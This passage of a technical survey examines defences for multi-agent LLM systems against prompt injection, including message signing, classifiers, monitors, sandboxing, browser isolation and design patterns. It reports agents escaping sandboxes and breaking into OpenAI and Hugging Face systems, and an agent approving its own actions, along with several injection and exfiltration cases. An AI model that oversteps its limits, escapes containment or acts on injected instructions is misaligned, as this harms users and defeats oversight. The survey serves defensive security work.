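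The formula can underestimate the risk if an attacker learns from failed attempts, because *p* then rises over time. Attempts also aren't independent when many people use the same agent. When the competition's organisers reran attacks that had succeeded on Claude and GPT models against those same models, at least half worked again. A page that misleads one user's agent is therefore quite likely to mislead the next user's.

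## Checking the messages that agents send each other

Training and filtering are meant to stop an injection when a model reads the page. If they fail, a developer can still stop it later, because the agent that read the page must send a message to an agent that can act on it. The ordinary software that carries these messages can verify a signature and a record of the sender, compare the message with a fixed format, run a classifier to detect instructions, or watch for unusual patterns of communication.

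### Six agents in a financial pipeline

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested all four checks on a system that analysed financial documents. An orchestrator divided the work among a retrieval agent that read company filings, a code agent that ran calculations, an analysis agent, a compliance agent that compared results with regulations, and an output agent. The attacker controlled some of the content the agents processed, but not the agents themselves.

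The researchers tested 14 kinds of attack in four categories, with 50 attack texts for each. An attempt succeeded if the target agent did something outside its permitted role.

| Where the attack acts | Attacks and success rates without the new defences |
|---|---|
| User input | Overriding the orchestrator's instructions (22%), impersonating a more privileged role (18%), redefining the task midway (16%) |
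| Tool outputs | Instructions in documents (48%), in replies from outside services (44%), in altered output fields (38%), in tool descriptions (42%) |
| Messages between agents | Instructions in an agent's reply (36%), replies so long that they push the receiver's instructions out of its context window (28%), imitation of system messages (34%), requests that bypass the usual chain of delegation (26%) |
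| The orchestrator's coordination | Sending tasks to the wrong agent (32%), corrupting the combined result (28%), preventing the workflow from stopping (24%) |

The next table shows the success rate in each category with each defence alone and with all of them together. The sanitiser combines the format check and the classifier with a limit on message length, so its results don't show the effect of each part. The researchers also tested tool permissions by role, which limit what an agent can do after an attack has misled it.

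| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signatures and sender record | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitiser | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tool permissions by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detection of unusual communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

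Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together reduced the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Averaging the last row over the 14 attacks gives 3.2%, and they don't explain the difference. The reduction is large on either figure, but it is weak evidence of how well the defences would protect a current system that browses the web. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and the retrieval agent read company filings, which are more orderly than the open web and harder for strangers to write in. The 31.2% may also be higher than the rate for any one model, because Paul and Nandy used the highest success rate among the three for each attack.

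The result is also limited because the researchers tested the defences with a fixed set of attack texts. They had earlier revised texts that failed against the agents' standing instructions. An attacker who knew about the sanitiser could revise the texts again to get past it, as the adaptive attacker did with DataFilter.

### What a signature proves

The sender's software signs a message by combining it with a secret key, and the receiver checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone has altered the message or sent it in another agent's name. Receivers can therefore reject messages that an outsider without a valid key inserts into the system.

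A hostile web page can get an instruction to the orchestrator without inserting a message itself. If WebSurfer reads the page and repeats the instruction to the orchestrator, WebSurfer's own software signs the report. The signature is valid and correctly identifies WebSurfer as the sender. Ghosh (2026) makes the same point in *PCM*, writing that a lying agent "signs its own lie" if it has its own key.

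This makes the fall from 31% to 2.8% surprising. Paul and Nandy argue that signing stops instructions in an agent's reply because an injection cannot forge a signature, but a misled agent would sign the reply itself. Perhaps the test delivered these attacks as unsigned messages, which the receivers would have quarantined. Paul and Nandy also don't claim that signing stops attacks that use overlong replies, which succeeded 28% of the time. If that rate had stayed the same, the average for the four attacks would have been at least 7%.

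For web content, the more relevant result is the one for tool outputs. Attacks succeeded 43% of the time with or without signatures.

Proof of identity might increase harm if it makes an orchestrator more trusting of an agent that has gone wrong. Mao and colleagues tested this in three kinds of agent software by proving to the orchestrator which model was behind each sub-agent. The average harm at the end of a task, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 17.6 to 24.1 in OpenCode and from 20.6 to 23.4 in Pi, but barely changed in OpenClaw. They tested only one orchestrator model, and the proof covered the sub-agents' models, not their messages, so the results suggest at most that signing messages could carry a similar risk.

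### What the sender record would need

Paul and Nandy attach a provenance record to each signed message. The record lists the agent that originated the message, the task that produced it and the earlier contributors. In the laptop task, the record for Coder's program could list WebSurfer, the orchestrator and Coder. That record would be accurate, but it would not show that the two-year warranty came from a customer's complaint.

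A useful record of where a message's contents came from would have to name outside sources as well as agents. It would have to do this for each value separately, because the price came from the shop and the warranty figure came from a customer. The record would also have to stay with each value when an agent paraphrases the message, and software would have to create it rather than the model that read the page.

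The software that receives the record needs a rule for using it. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) describes a common rule that labels everything a tool returns as untrusted and forbids untrusted content from triggering sensitive actions, such as sending email. This rule is hard to apply to a shared conversation. Once a model has read both the shop's listing and the review, software outside the model can't tell which one influenced a sentence in its reply. The safe choice is to label the whole reply as untrusted, and soon almost everything the agents write carries the label. Some single-agent systems avoid this by having an interpreter track each value.

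Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages, addresses the narrower problem of verifying an agent's claim to have done something. The receiver checks the claim against records that the agent could not have written. The agent's tool calls go through a separate signing service, which holds the keys and logs each call. For important calls, another trusted component runs the tool and reports the result, so the agent cannot invent a success. The agent attaches the relevant log entries to its message, and the receiver marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed, never accepting the agent's word alone as proof.

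Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, of which 712 contained a lie or other deception. A receiver using Google's Agent2Agent protocol without such evidence accepted all 712. With Proof-Carrying Messages, the receiver rejected 626, accepted 76 with a warning that something was unproven, and wrongly accepted 10. In all ten, the agent cited a test that had passed before a later change to the code made it fail.

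The protocol covers only four kinds of claim: that a test command passed, that a named person approved something, that the agent reached a particular host, and that it wrote a particular file. WebSurfer could prove that it had contacted the second shop, but not what warranty information the page contained, let alone that it was correct.

Records of this kind would be more useful against the false status reports in Triedman and colleagues' attacks. If the browser software kept its own log of errors, the orchestrator's software could check WebSurfer's report against that log. An error that appeared only in the page's text would have no matching entry in the log.

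### Fixed formats and classifiers

A fixed format works best when the receiver needs little information. For the laptop task, the developer could require WebSurfer to return one number for the price and another for the years of warranty. The software would reject any reply containing a sentence, so an instruction from the page could not reach Coder in words. The mistaken 2 would still pass because it is a valid number. WebSurfer also could not report that the warranty is behind another tab, and adding a free-text field for this would let injected instructions reach Coder.

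Classifiers can check free text, but they raise false alarms. Paul and Nandy's classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of clean inputs, and a typical run of their system involved 15 messages between agents. If the errors are independent, a clean run has about a 29% chance (1 − 0.977¹⁵) of at least one false alarm. If one message in 1,000 contained an injection, there would be about 23 false alarms for every injection.

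*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of injection detectors, measures how many attacks a detector catches when its threshold allows only 1% false alarms. A detector can miss most attacks even at a looser threshold. In *CASPIAN* (2026), a study of attacks that spread between agents, the classifier Prompt Guard 2 caught 28.4% of these attacks in AutoGen at a false alarm rate of 5%.

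Paul and Nandy estimate that signing takes 3 milliseconds per message and sanitising takes 12, which together add only 225 milliseconds to a run of 4.8 seconds. Their sanitiser had no effect on attacks in messages between agents, although it checked every message entering or leaving an agent and had a length limit meant to stop overlong replies. Paul and Nandy don't explain this strange result.

### Watching for unusual communication

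The last of the four checks covers the whole run. *SentinelAgent* represents a multi-agent system as a graph, with agents and tools as nodes and the messages and tool calls between them as edges. Before a run, it uses the system's configuration to map the permitted connections. A language model then drafts a list of normal and suspicious behaviours for each agent, and security experts correct it.

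During the run, the monitor adds each event to the graph. It checks nodes for agents departing from their roles, edges for injected instructions in messages, and longer paths for matches with a library of known attacks. When a path matches, the monitor repeats the node and edge checks with stricter settings. If it still finds nothing wrong, it refers the case to a person.

One of the two case studies used Magentic-One. In some runs, the user asked the system to open a website and process its content. Text on the page led the orchestrator to have the executor run a program that copied a settings file from the user's computer to an outside server. The paper reports that, in the Magentic-One attacks, SentinelAgent detected suspicious instructions reaching the orchestrator, the orchestrator's failure to check its choice of tool, and forbidden behaviour by the executor. It also matched the whole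 sequence to a known attack path.

That path ran from the orchestrator to the browser agent and the web, back to the orchestrator, and then through the executor to the user's files. The honest laptop task follows much the same path, since it also reads web pages and then runs a program that saves a file. The path alone therefore isn't enough to distinguish the two, so the monitor has to check the content of the messages, mostly with language models. The paper acknowledges that these models can make mistakes and that attackers can mislead them.

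There is little evidence that SentinelAgent works. The paper gives no detection or false alarm rates, and its record of the website run shows the upload finishing, with no output from the monitor. Paul and Nandy's detector reduced the success of attacks on the orchestrator's coordination by 84%, but the success of attacks through tool outputs fell only from 43% to 38%. Their detector also doesn't hold messages while it checks them, so an alert may come after the harm is done.

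### A second agent reads the same page

A developer might instead send another agent to check the work, but that agent can follow the same injected instruction, as happened in a run that Mao and colleagues describe. A user asked for advice on Python programming from a local page, which also contained an injected instruction to delete a file. The first agent fetched the page, deleted the file and returned the advice. The orchestrator then sent a second agent to verify the result. The second agent fetched the same page, confirmed that the title, headings and nine requested topics were correct, and also carried out the deletion instruction. The final answer did not mention the missing file.

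As in Mao and colleagues' other tests, only one of the four sub-agents had a harmful goal from the start, in this case the goal of the injected instruction. Two agents followed the instruction, so the page must have misled at least one of them. All four ran the same model, Minimax-M2.5. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents running the same model are likely to share blind spots, and Mao and colleagues' wider results support this. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of cases when a correction came from an agent in its own model family, compared with 3.3% when it came from another family.

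When two checks are used together, giving them different data sources seems to matter more than using different models. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, had pairs of small models check proposed changes to software systems, and a change went ahead only if both checks approved it. They varied whether the checks used the same model and whether they used the same data source.

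| | Same source | One check used an independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model for both checks | 74.2% of unsafe changes approved | 33.3% |
| Different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source reduced wrong approvals by about 41 percentage points, while changing the model reduced them by about 11. The faults in this experiment were mostly out-of-date data, not attacks. The effect did not appear in a separate test on financial questions, which the small models handled badly. An independent source helps only if it has not also failed. When every source was unreliable, even the best combination approved 41.4% of unsafe changes.

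Wang and Mannby found that showing an agent the original source can be enough to correct an error in another agent's report. In a simulated chain, an attacking agent misled a worker, which reported its conclusions to an agent that combined results. All five models tested in the combining role adopted the error, but none did when a verifier retrieved and quoted the source, even though the workers were still misled.

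Quoting a hostile page accurately only repeats the attack. In the laptop task, a second browser agent could return to the shop's page and find the same review. The manufacturer's published warranty terms would be a better check, because the reviewer has no control over them. Zheng and colleagues recommend that software record where each tool result originally came from and count checks that share a source as one check.

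Agents often ignore evidence of an error even when they have it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 72% of failed runs already contained something that contradicted the error, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), agents checked one another's claims only when the system's rules required it.

Giving the agent better evidence therefore isn't enough. When Zheng and colleagues showed an agent data from the independent source and let it revise an unsafe proposal, 69.8% of proposals remained unsafe. The timing of a correction also matters. In Mao and colleagues' tests, the risk still spread in 13.4% of cases when a correction came before the first action, and in 56.5% when it came afterwards. Software that blocks an action until an independent check has passed would address both problems, but it would slow the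 system and sometimes block legitimate work.

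## Limiting what each agent can reach

A check on messages can miss an injection, and the compromised agent then acts with whatever permissions it has. Privilege separation limits those permissions in advance. The developer gives few permissions to the agents that read untrusted content, and ordinary software enforces the limits regardless of what the models output. Magentic-One keeps the browser and the command shell in different agents, but hostile pages still got it to run an attacker's program. Each agent therefore needs its own limits, even if it never opens a web page.

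### Enforcing a policy outside the model

An operating system treats every program as untrusted and controls which files each one may open. In May 2026, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argued that developers should treat an agent's model the same way. The model can request any action, but a component called a reference monitor checks each request against a written policy and permits or rejects it. An attacker who gains complete control of the model can still do only what the policy allows.

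Under the principle of least privilege, the policy gives each agent only the permissions its task requires. The monitor must check every request, a requirement that security researchers call complete mediation. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the policy to hold, including the operating system, the sandbox and the monitor. The paper recommends keeping this base small to give attackers less to exploit. It excludes the model from the base because nobody can prove in advance which requests a model will allow.

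A single exception can defeat these restrictions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but it mistakenly exempted a common network-testing command. An injection hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and use that command to send them out in a DNS lookup, the request that converts a site's name into a numerical address. This attack is one of eleven real attacks that the paper analyses, all of which involved information flowing where it should not. At least six also involved excessive permissions.

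Critics object that a sufficiently capable model will escape any sandbox, and one incident seems to support them. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some model safeguards switched off, agents in separate sandboxes communicated through a shared service for downloading software packages. They also used the service to get around network restrictions and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outside attacker directed them. The paper attributes the escape to how OpenAI built the containment, because the package service made unauthorised requests on the agents' behalf. That is fair, but almost any escape could be blamed on a flaw in containment. It remains unclear whether developers can find and close every indirect route, which the paper agrees is difficult.

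Writing the policy is also hard because an agent's task, and so the permissions it needs, changes with each request. A phone app does a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the permissions once. A language model could write a new policy for each agent request, but then an unpredictable component would determine what the monitor enforces.

### Limits for each role in the laptop task

The laptop comparison needs only a few permissions. If the user then asks the system to buy the best laptop, the system also needs an account at a shop. The table shows what six common limits would do in that case.

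| Limit | In the laptop task | Harm it removes | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools granted by role | WebSurfer can use the browser, and only ComputerTerminal can run code | A misled WebSurfer cannot run a program itself | WebSurfer's report can still lead the orchestrator to have ComputerTerminal run one |
| Browser profile without the user's logins | WebSurfer visits the shops as a stranger | A page cannot use the user's existing accounts | False prices and warranties still reach the table |
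| Container for code | The script runs where it can reach only an output folder | A hostile program cannot read the user's other files | It can change or delete anything in that folder |
| Restricted network destinations | WebSurfer can reach the three shops, and the container has no network access | A hostile program cannot download more code or send data out | The shops' own pages can still carry injections |
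| Short-lived credentials | The system gets permission for one order at one shop, which expires in ten minutes | A thief cannot use the credential later or at another shop | The agent can still order the wrong laptop |
| Human approval | The user confirms the order before the shop receives it | The user can stop a purchase that looks wrong | A mistaken warranty comparison may look right |

Software must enforce each agent's list of allowed tools, because a model can fail to follow an instruction not to use one. Even then, a misled agent can send a request to a more powerful agent. In Paul and Nandy's tests, role permissions alone did little to stop attacks through tool outputs.

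The other limits hardly hindered this task. Without network access, ComputerTerminal could not have downloaded the missing library, but Coder wrote a version that didn't need it. Other tasks may not have a similar workaround.

OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends credentials that expire quickly and work only for a particular task and resource. It also advises keeping them out of the agent's context window, because the model could reveal credentials stored there. Stopping an agent doesn't cancel a credential that another service already holds, so the software has to revoke it separately.

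A valid credential doesn't show that the user wanted a particular action. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but nobody asked it to sign a new contract. Similarly, a laptop order could stay within the user's budget but include an extended warranty the user never requested.

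### What a container does not protect

A container protects the rest of the computer, but not the data and accounts available inside the container. Developers often share a folder with the container so that programs can read input and save output. If that folder also holds the user's tax returns, a hostile program can read them. Similarly, if an agent is logged in to a shop through a browser in the container, an instruction in a product review could lead it to place an order, and the container would let that order through just like one the user requested.

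*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tests how much such protections matter. The system it describes is a Microsoft research prototype adapted from Magentic-One to involve the user more closely. It runs its browser and code in Docker containers, and the browser is separate from the user's own, so it starts without any logins. The researchers tried 24 adversarial scenarios, including injections, phishing pages and direct requests to read private keys, and none succeeded with the default settings.

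They then switched off the protections in an experimental version running GPT-4o. Injections led it to send out private keys, search email for one-time login codes and create a new access key for a GitHub account. In one case, the system logged in to its own interface to approve its actions.

This is good evidence that the protections were necessary, though 24 internal scenarios are too few to estimate how often they would fail. The default result also depended on limited access. Mozannar and colleagues explain that even actions the user approved could not have reached sensitive resources, partly because the browser had no saved logins. A user who logs in to a shop through Magentic-UI loses some of that protection.

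### Why browser sessions need their own boundary

When a user logs in to a website, the site usually stores a cookie in the browser, and the browser sends it back with later requests to identify the user. An agent built into that browser can therefore act as the user on every site where the user is logged in.

In January 2026, the security company behind Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divided such a browser into four trust zones:

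- the chat context, which contains the conversation and the agent's working state
- third-party servers, including those that run the model
- the sites the user visits, each with its own private data
- the external network, including attackers' websites

Each tool can move data between zones. An injection moves an attacker's text from the network into the chat, where it can mislead the user. If the agent can also make web requests, the attacker can get it to send the conversation out. If the agent can also read sites where the user is logged in, the attacker can steal private data from them. Trail of Bits demonstrated all three kinds of attack but didn't name the browsers because their vendors declined coordinated disclosure.

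In another test, a user asked the agent to summarise a page, and the page led it to open a login link. The link silently logged the user in to an account the attacker controlled, where the user might then enter private information.

The simplest remedy is to give the agent a separate browser that shares no cookies, history or stored data with the user's own. This also stops the agent from doing anything that requires the user's accounts, unless the user logs in again.

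Trail of Bits recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents as a more flexible solution. The software would list the origins whose content has entered the chat. If the list were empty, the agent could make requests freely. If it contained one origin, the agent could contact only that origin. If it contained two or more, the agent could make no requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

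Under this rule, WebSurfer could read the first laptop shop's site but could not then open the second. A developer could avoid this limit by giving each shop its own browser and agent, with the agent returning only a price and a warranty period. The orchestrator would then hold data from three origins and could not place an order, but a container without network access could still calculate the yearly costs.

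### The same-origin policy in seven AI browsers

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested whether AI browsers keep sites apart. In late January and early February 2026, the two University of Washington researchers built test pages, some with embedded frames from another origin. They opened the pages in seven browsers or browser extensions and asked each agent to summarise them, answer questions about them and fill in text fields. They tested ChatGPT Atlas with and without Agent Mode, which lets it operate web pages.

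| Browser | Read a frame from another origin | Typed into a page at the user's request | Read a masked password | Followed a simple instruction on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | With permission | No | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes, in its logged-in state | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, with Auto Browse | No | No |
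| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No | No |

Four of the seven products could both read a frame from another origin and type into a page, so an injection that misled their agents could move data from one site to another. In these products, the same-origin policy protects data only as well as the model resists injection. Claude for Chrome could also run new scripts inside other sites' pages, which would give a successful attacker more control.

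The researchers completed the attack on Atlas in Agent Mode. In one version, a page stole content from a frame embedded in it, and in the other, the frame stole content from the page around it, as a malicious advertisement on an email site might. The second version is more worrying, because frames on the modern web seldom contain private information for a page to steal.

The tests show what each agent did, which is not always what it could do. Some agents may have lacked the necessary access, while others had it and refused. Roesner and Kohlbrenner used only basic injections, so the refusals in the last column are weak evidence of safety. An agent that isolates frames also doesn't necessarily isolate tabs. Edge, for example, ignored embedded frames but was the only product that freely read tabs from different origins.

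Memory can also carry information across trust boundaries. Comet remembered facts from several sites and combined them in one answer. If a user once visited a fake bank site, an agent might later give the fake site's phone number as the bank's own, even without a prompt injection.

The researchers describe the responses from Brave, Google and Microsoft as thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full end-to-end injection attack, although the paper describes its attack on Atlas as a full proof of concept. According to a later University of Washington news article, Perplexity also declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the study. The products may have changed since, but the results are a good reason to give a browser agent its own session instead of the user's.

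### Rules for sequences of actions

A list of permitted tools can allow ComputerTerminal to run code, but it can't withdraw that permission after an agent has read an untrusted page. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (January 2026) introduces SEAgent, which adds rules that can. SEAgent uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy binds every agent and no agent can grant another an exception.

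In SEAgent, the developer labels each tool. The labels record whether the tool acts on local, external or physical things; whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive the action is; and whether its output is trustworthy or private. Agents and databases have simpler labels. While the system works on a request, SEAgent records each message and tool call as a connection in a graph. Before every new tool call, ordinary software compares the paths in the graph with the policy and allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. If no rule in the policy matches, the call goes ahead.

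One rule blocks any path from unfiltered external content to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. The rule applies regardless of how many agents are in between or how they word their messages, so it should stop a false status report from a web page before the executor runs the attacker's program.

However, the same rule would block the legitimate laptop task, because Coder's script runs after WebSurfer has read the shops' pages. The developer could have SEAgent ask the user instead of blocking the script. The developer could also replace ComputerTerminal with a simple calculator labeled as low-sensitivity.

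With SEAgent, no attacks succeeded in AgentDojo or InjecAgent. Without a defence, 39.1% of attacks in AgentDojo succeeded. But SEAgent's effect on ordinary work was measured on a different benchmark, API-Bank, so the AgentDojo result doesn't show how many legitimate AgentDojo tasks SEAgent's rules would block.

SEAgent raised two false alarms in API-Bank, both in tasks with three or more tools, where the false alarm rate was 5.1%. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The paper suggests labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the alarms but also let through anything a stranger had added to an article. In a second version of the test, with SEAgent's memory component switched on, 68.3% of tool calls were correct, compared with 73.0% for an undefended agent.

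There is less evidence for systems with several agents. The paper describes one case, in which SEAgent stops the front-door attack discussed earlier. It also reports that SEAgent completed more travel and mortgage tasks than an undefended system with several agents, but the security rules were off for that test. SEAgent assumes that tools come from a trusted supplier, which rules out tools that websites define through WebMCP.

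### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler way to decide which permissions can go together. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate externally

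An agent that needs to process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally should not work without supervision, such as human approval. Meta gives the example of a web research assistant that reads arbitrary pages and fills in forms, so it processes untrusted input and communicates externally. To keep it away from sensitive data, the developer runs its browser in a sandbox without saved sessions and limits its access to private information.

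The laptop comparison fits this pattern. In a multi-agent system, though, the developer has to apply the rule to the whole team. WebSurfer has A, FileSurfer might have B if it can open private documents, and ComputerTerminal has C. Each agent may satisfy the rule by itself, but their shared conversation connects all three.

An agent can change its combination of capabilities during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet while it can read untrusted text and communicate externally, then loses the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because the untrusted text is still in the agent's context.

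Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the most serious consequences of injection. It doesn't cover misinformation, so a system that followed it perfectly could still accept the customer's opinion about the laptop warranty.

### Asking a person

Buying the laptop through the user's account requires all three properties, so someone has to approve the order. Magentic-UI uses two stages to decide when to ask for approval. First, its developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a language model judges each click. Approval for placing an order therefore depends on the model's judgment, which makes this check weaker than a fixed rule. A developer could reduce that dependence by requiring approval for every payment.

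Frequent requests cause approval fatigue, where people start approving without reading. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that users don't reliably notice or act on warnings, and that frequent prompts lead to less secure behaviour. WebSurfer can take dozens of actions in one task, so asking the user to approve every click would probably make the fatigue worse.

Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI. Six thought adding an item to a shopping cart was too minor to need approval, while two preferred extra approval requests to make sure they missed nothing. People wanted to approve payments and emails. One participant noticed that the system was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial site but trusted the answer anyway. The study shows what people found annoying or reassuring, but it was small and involved no attacks, so it doesn't measure how often they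 would approve a harmful action.

SEAgent lets users permanently allow a pattern of actions, which reduces repeated questions but can turn one careless click into a lasting exception. It seems better to ask rarely and show enough detail for the user to make an informed decision. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. For the laptop order, the user should see the model, seller, total price and delivery address. Ordinary software should take these details from the order itself, not from WebSurfer's description. The agents must also have no access to the approval screen, because Magentic-UI approved its own actions in one experiment.

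Approval can also come too late. OpenAI points out that approving an outgoing message doesn't undo the agent's earlier access to sensitive records, which may already have leaked by another permitted route.

### What the frameworks do by default

Microsoft's open-source systems leave different amounts of this work to the developer.

| System | Default | Advice or optional protection |
|---|---|---|
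| Magentic-One in AutoGen | Runs code without approval, in Docker if available and otherwise directly on the user's computer | The developer can add an approval function, and the documentation warns that WebSurfer may be susceptible to injection |
| Magentic pattern in Agent Framework | The developer chooses the agents and their tools | The developer can have a person review the plan |
| Magentic-UI | Runs its browser and code in Docker, asks the user to approve the plan, and asks again before actions it judges irreversible | Users should share only essential files, avoid logging in to websites through the agent and review proposed actions carefully |

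Someone who follows a short AutoGen tutorial without Docker may never notice the warning that their code is running outside a container. Refusing to run the code would be a safer default.

Magentic-UI has much stronger defaults. Users can also list the websites the browser may visit, and the system requests approval before visiting any others. They can set it to request approval for every action. Microsoft's repository for the project now covers a version called MagenticLite, which has settings for the sandbox and tool approval.

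Even so, Mozannar and colleagues' advice not to log in to websites through Magentic-UI is hard to reconcile with some of the system's intended uses. Their opening example is an employee who enters payment details to book a shuttle. Buying a laptop could raise the same conflict, but the user could let the system compare the shops without an account, then place the order in an ordinary browser.

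## Six design patterns that keep untrusted text away from decisions

Permissions limit what an agent can do after a page has misled it. A developer can also design the system so that a page's text never reaches the model that makes decisions, or reaches it only in a form too narrow to hold an instruction. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger actions that harm the system or its surroundings. The agent's output must also be safe for whatever receives it next, so it must not leak private data through a link or steer another agent.

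Willison (2025) explains the principle in a commentary also titled *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. He reasons that any exposure to hostile text makes all of the model's output untrustworthy, so a developer should assume that the attacker controls whatever the model does next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. Their patterns suit agents with a specific job, and most of the patterns improve security by preventing the agent from doing some tasks.

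### Action-selector

In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request in ordinary language into a choice from a list of actions that the developer wrote in advance. Software sends the result straight to the user, and the model never sees it. For example, a shop's chatbot can fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the page for changing a password.

No model reads the untrusted content, so an injection there can't affect the model's choice of action. A customer might still paste in a hostile request that leads the model to choose the wrong action, but every action available to it should be safe to run. The drawback is that the agent can't do anything that depends on what it finds.

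For the laptop task, such an agent could open the three shops' pages for the user or run an existing price-comparison tool. It could not read the pages itself, so it would miss the warranty that the second shop lists behind a tab.

### Plan-then-execute

An agent can read untrusted content more safely if it has already committed to a plan. In this pattern, the model writes a fixed list of tool calls after seeing only the user's request. It may read the results as it works through the list, but they can't change which tools it calls or in what order, a property called control-flow integrity.

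Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The assistant plans to read the calendar and then email the boss at a particular address. An instruction in a calendar entry can't add a third step or change the address, because the plan fixes both, but it can change the email's contents.

The harm an injection can still cause depends on what the planned tools can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant whose plan contains only search and move commands. An injection could still lead it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. *SPA* (2026), a paper on information-flow control in agents, adds that such an attack needs no instruction. The agent may follow the user's plan exactly but send money to a bank account the attacker supplied.

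The laptop plan would be to read three pages, write a script, run it and save a table. A page couldn't add a purchase to the plan, but it could influence the script, because Coder writes the script after the system has read the pages. The plan would also have no step for opening the second shop's specifications tab.

### Map-reduce

In the map-reduce pattern, a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a result in a restricted form. This is the "map" step. The "reduce" step combines the results, using either ordinary code that tolerates a few bad entries or a model with tools. If it uses a model, software must first check the results, for example that each is a number.

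To collect a month's invoices, a separate copy of the model reads each file and answers "Is this an invoice?" with yes or no. Another model then emails the matching files to the accounts department. An attacker can get a hostile file accepted as an invoice, but could have done the same by writing a fake invoice. The file can't make the agent read other files or send them elsewhere.

Reading documents separately matters most when they compete. If one model reads a whole stack of CVs, one CV can contain an instruction to reject the others. With map-reduce, a candidate can inflate only their own score. But the developer or user has to choose the scoring categories in advance, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that shoppers unfamiliar with a product may leave out relevant categories.

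In the laptop task, a separate copy of the model would read each shop's page and return a price and a number of years, and ordinary code would do the division. The second shop could misstate its own price but not the first shop's. The system couldn't answer questions that require reading the pages together, such as whether two warranties cover the same faults.

### Dual LLM

Map-reduce is a special case of a design that Willison (2023) proposed two years earlier in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A planning model, which he calls the privileged LLM, receives the user's request and can use tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them. The planning model never receives free text from the quarantined model and works with variable names instead.

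If the user asks for a summary of his latest email, the system works like this:

1. The planning model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it as variable 1.
2. The planning model asks for a summary of variable 1.
3. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as variable 2. It tells the planning model only that the summary is ready.
4. The planning model asks the controller to display variable 2, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

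An injection in the email can falsify the summary, but it can't get the planning model to call a tool. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". The design makes the software more complicated and the assistant less pleasant to use, and any mistake that lets raw text reach the planning model undoes the protection. The displayed text could also trick the user into doing something harmful, such as pasting private data into a website.

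The variables may also contain wrong values. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) discusses a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in Willison's design. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and mentions that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The planning model then sends the document to the attacker while still following its plan.

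For the laptop task, the planning model could have each price and warranty stored as a variable and pass the variables to a calculator. It would get no signal that the second shop's page showed no warranty, so it couldn't respond by opening the tab.

### Code-then-execute

The planning model can also write a complete program before the system reads anything untrusted. Ordinary software runs the program, which calls tools and quarantined models. As in plan-then-execute, a web page can't add steps, but a program can contain loops and conditions, and it specifies which value goes into which call. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind researchers, implements this pattern and also tracks where each value came from.

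An injection can still alter the values that the program handles. The planning model also can't look at the results and revise its plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the idea to an assistant that answers questions from a database. A program queries and analyses the data without any model reading it, so the assistant can no longer judge whether the data answers the question.

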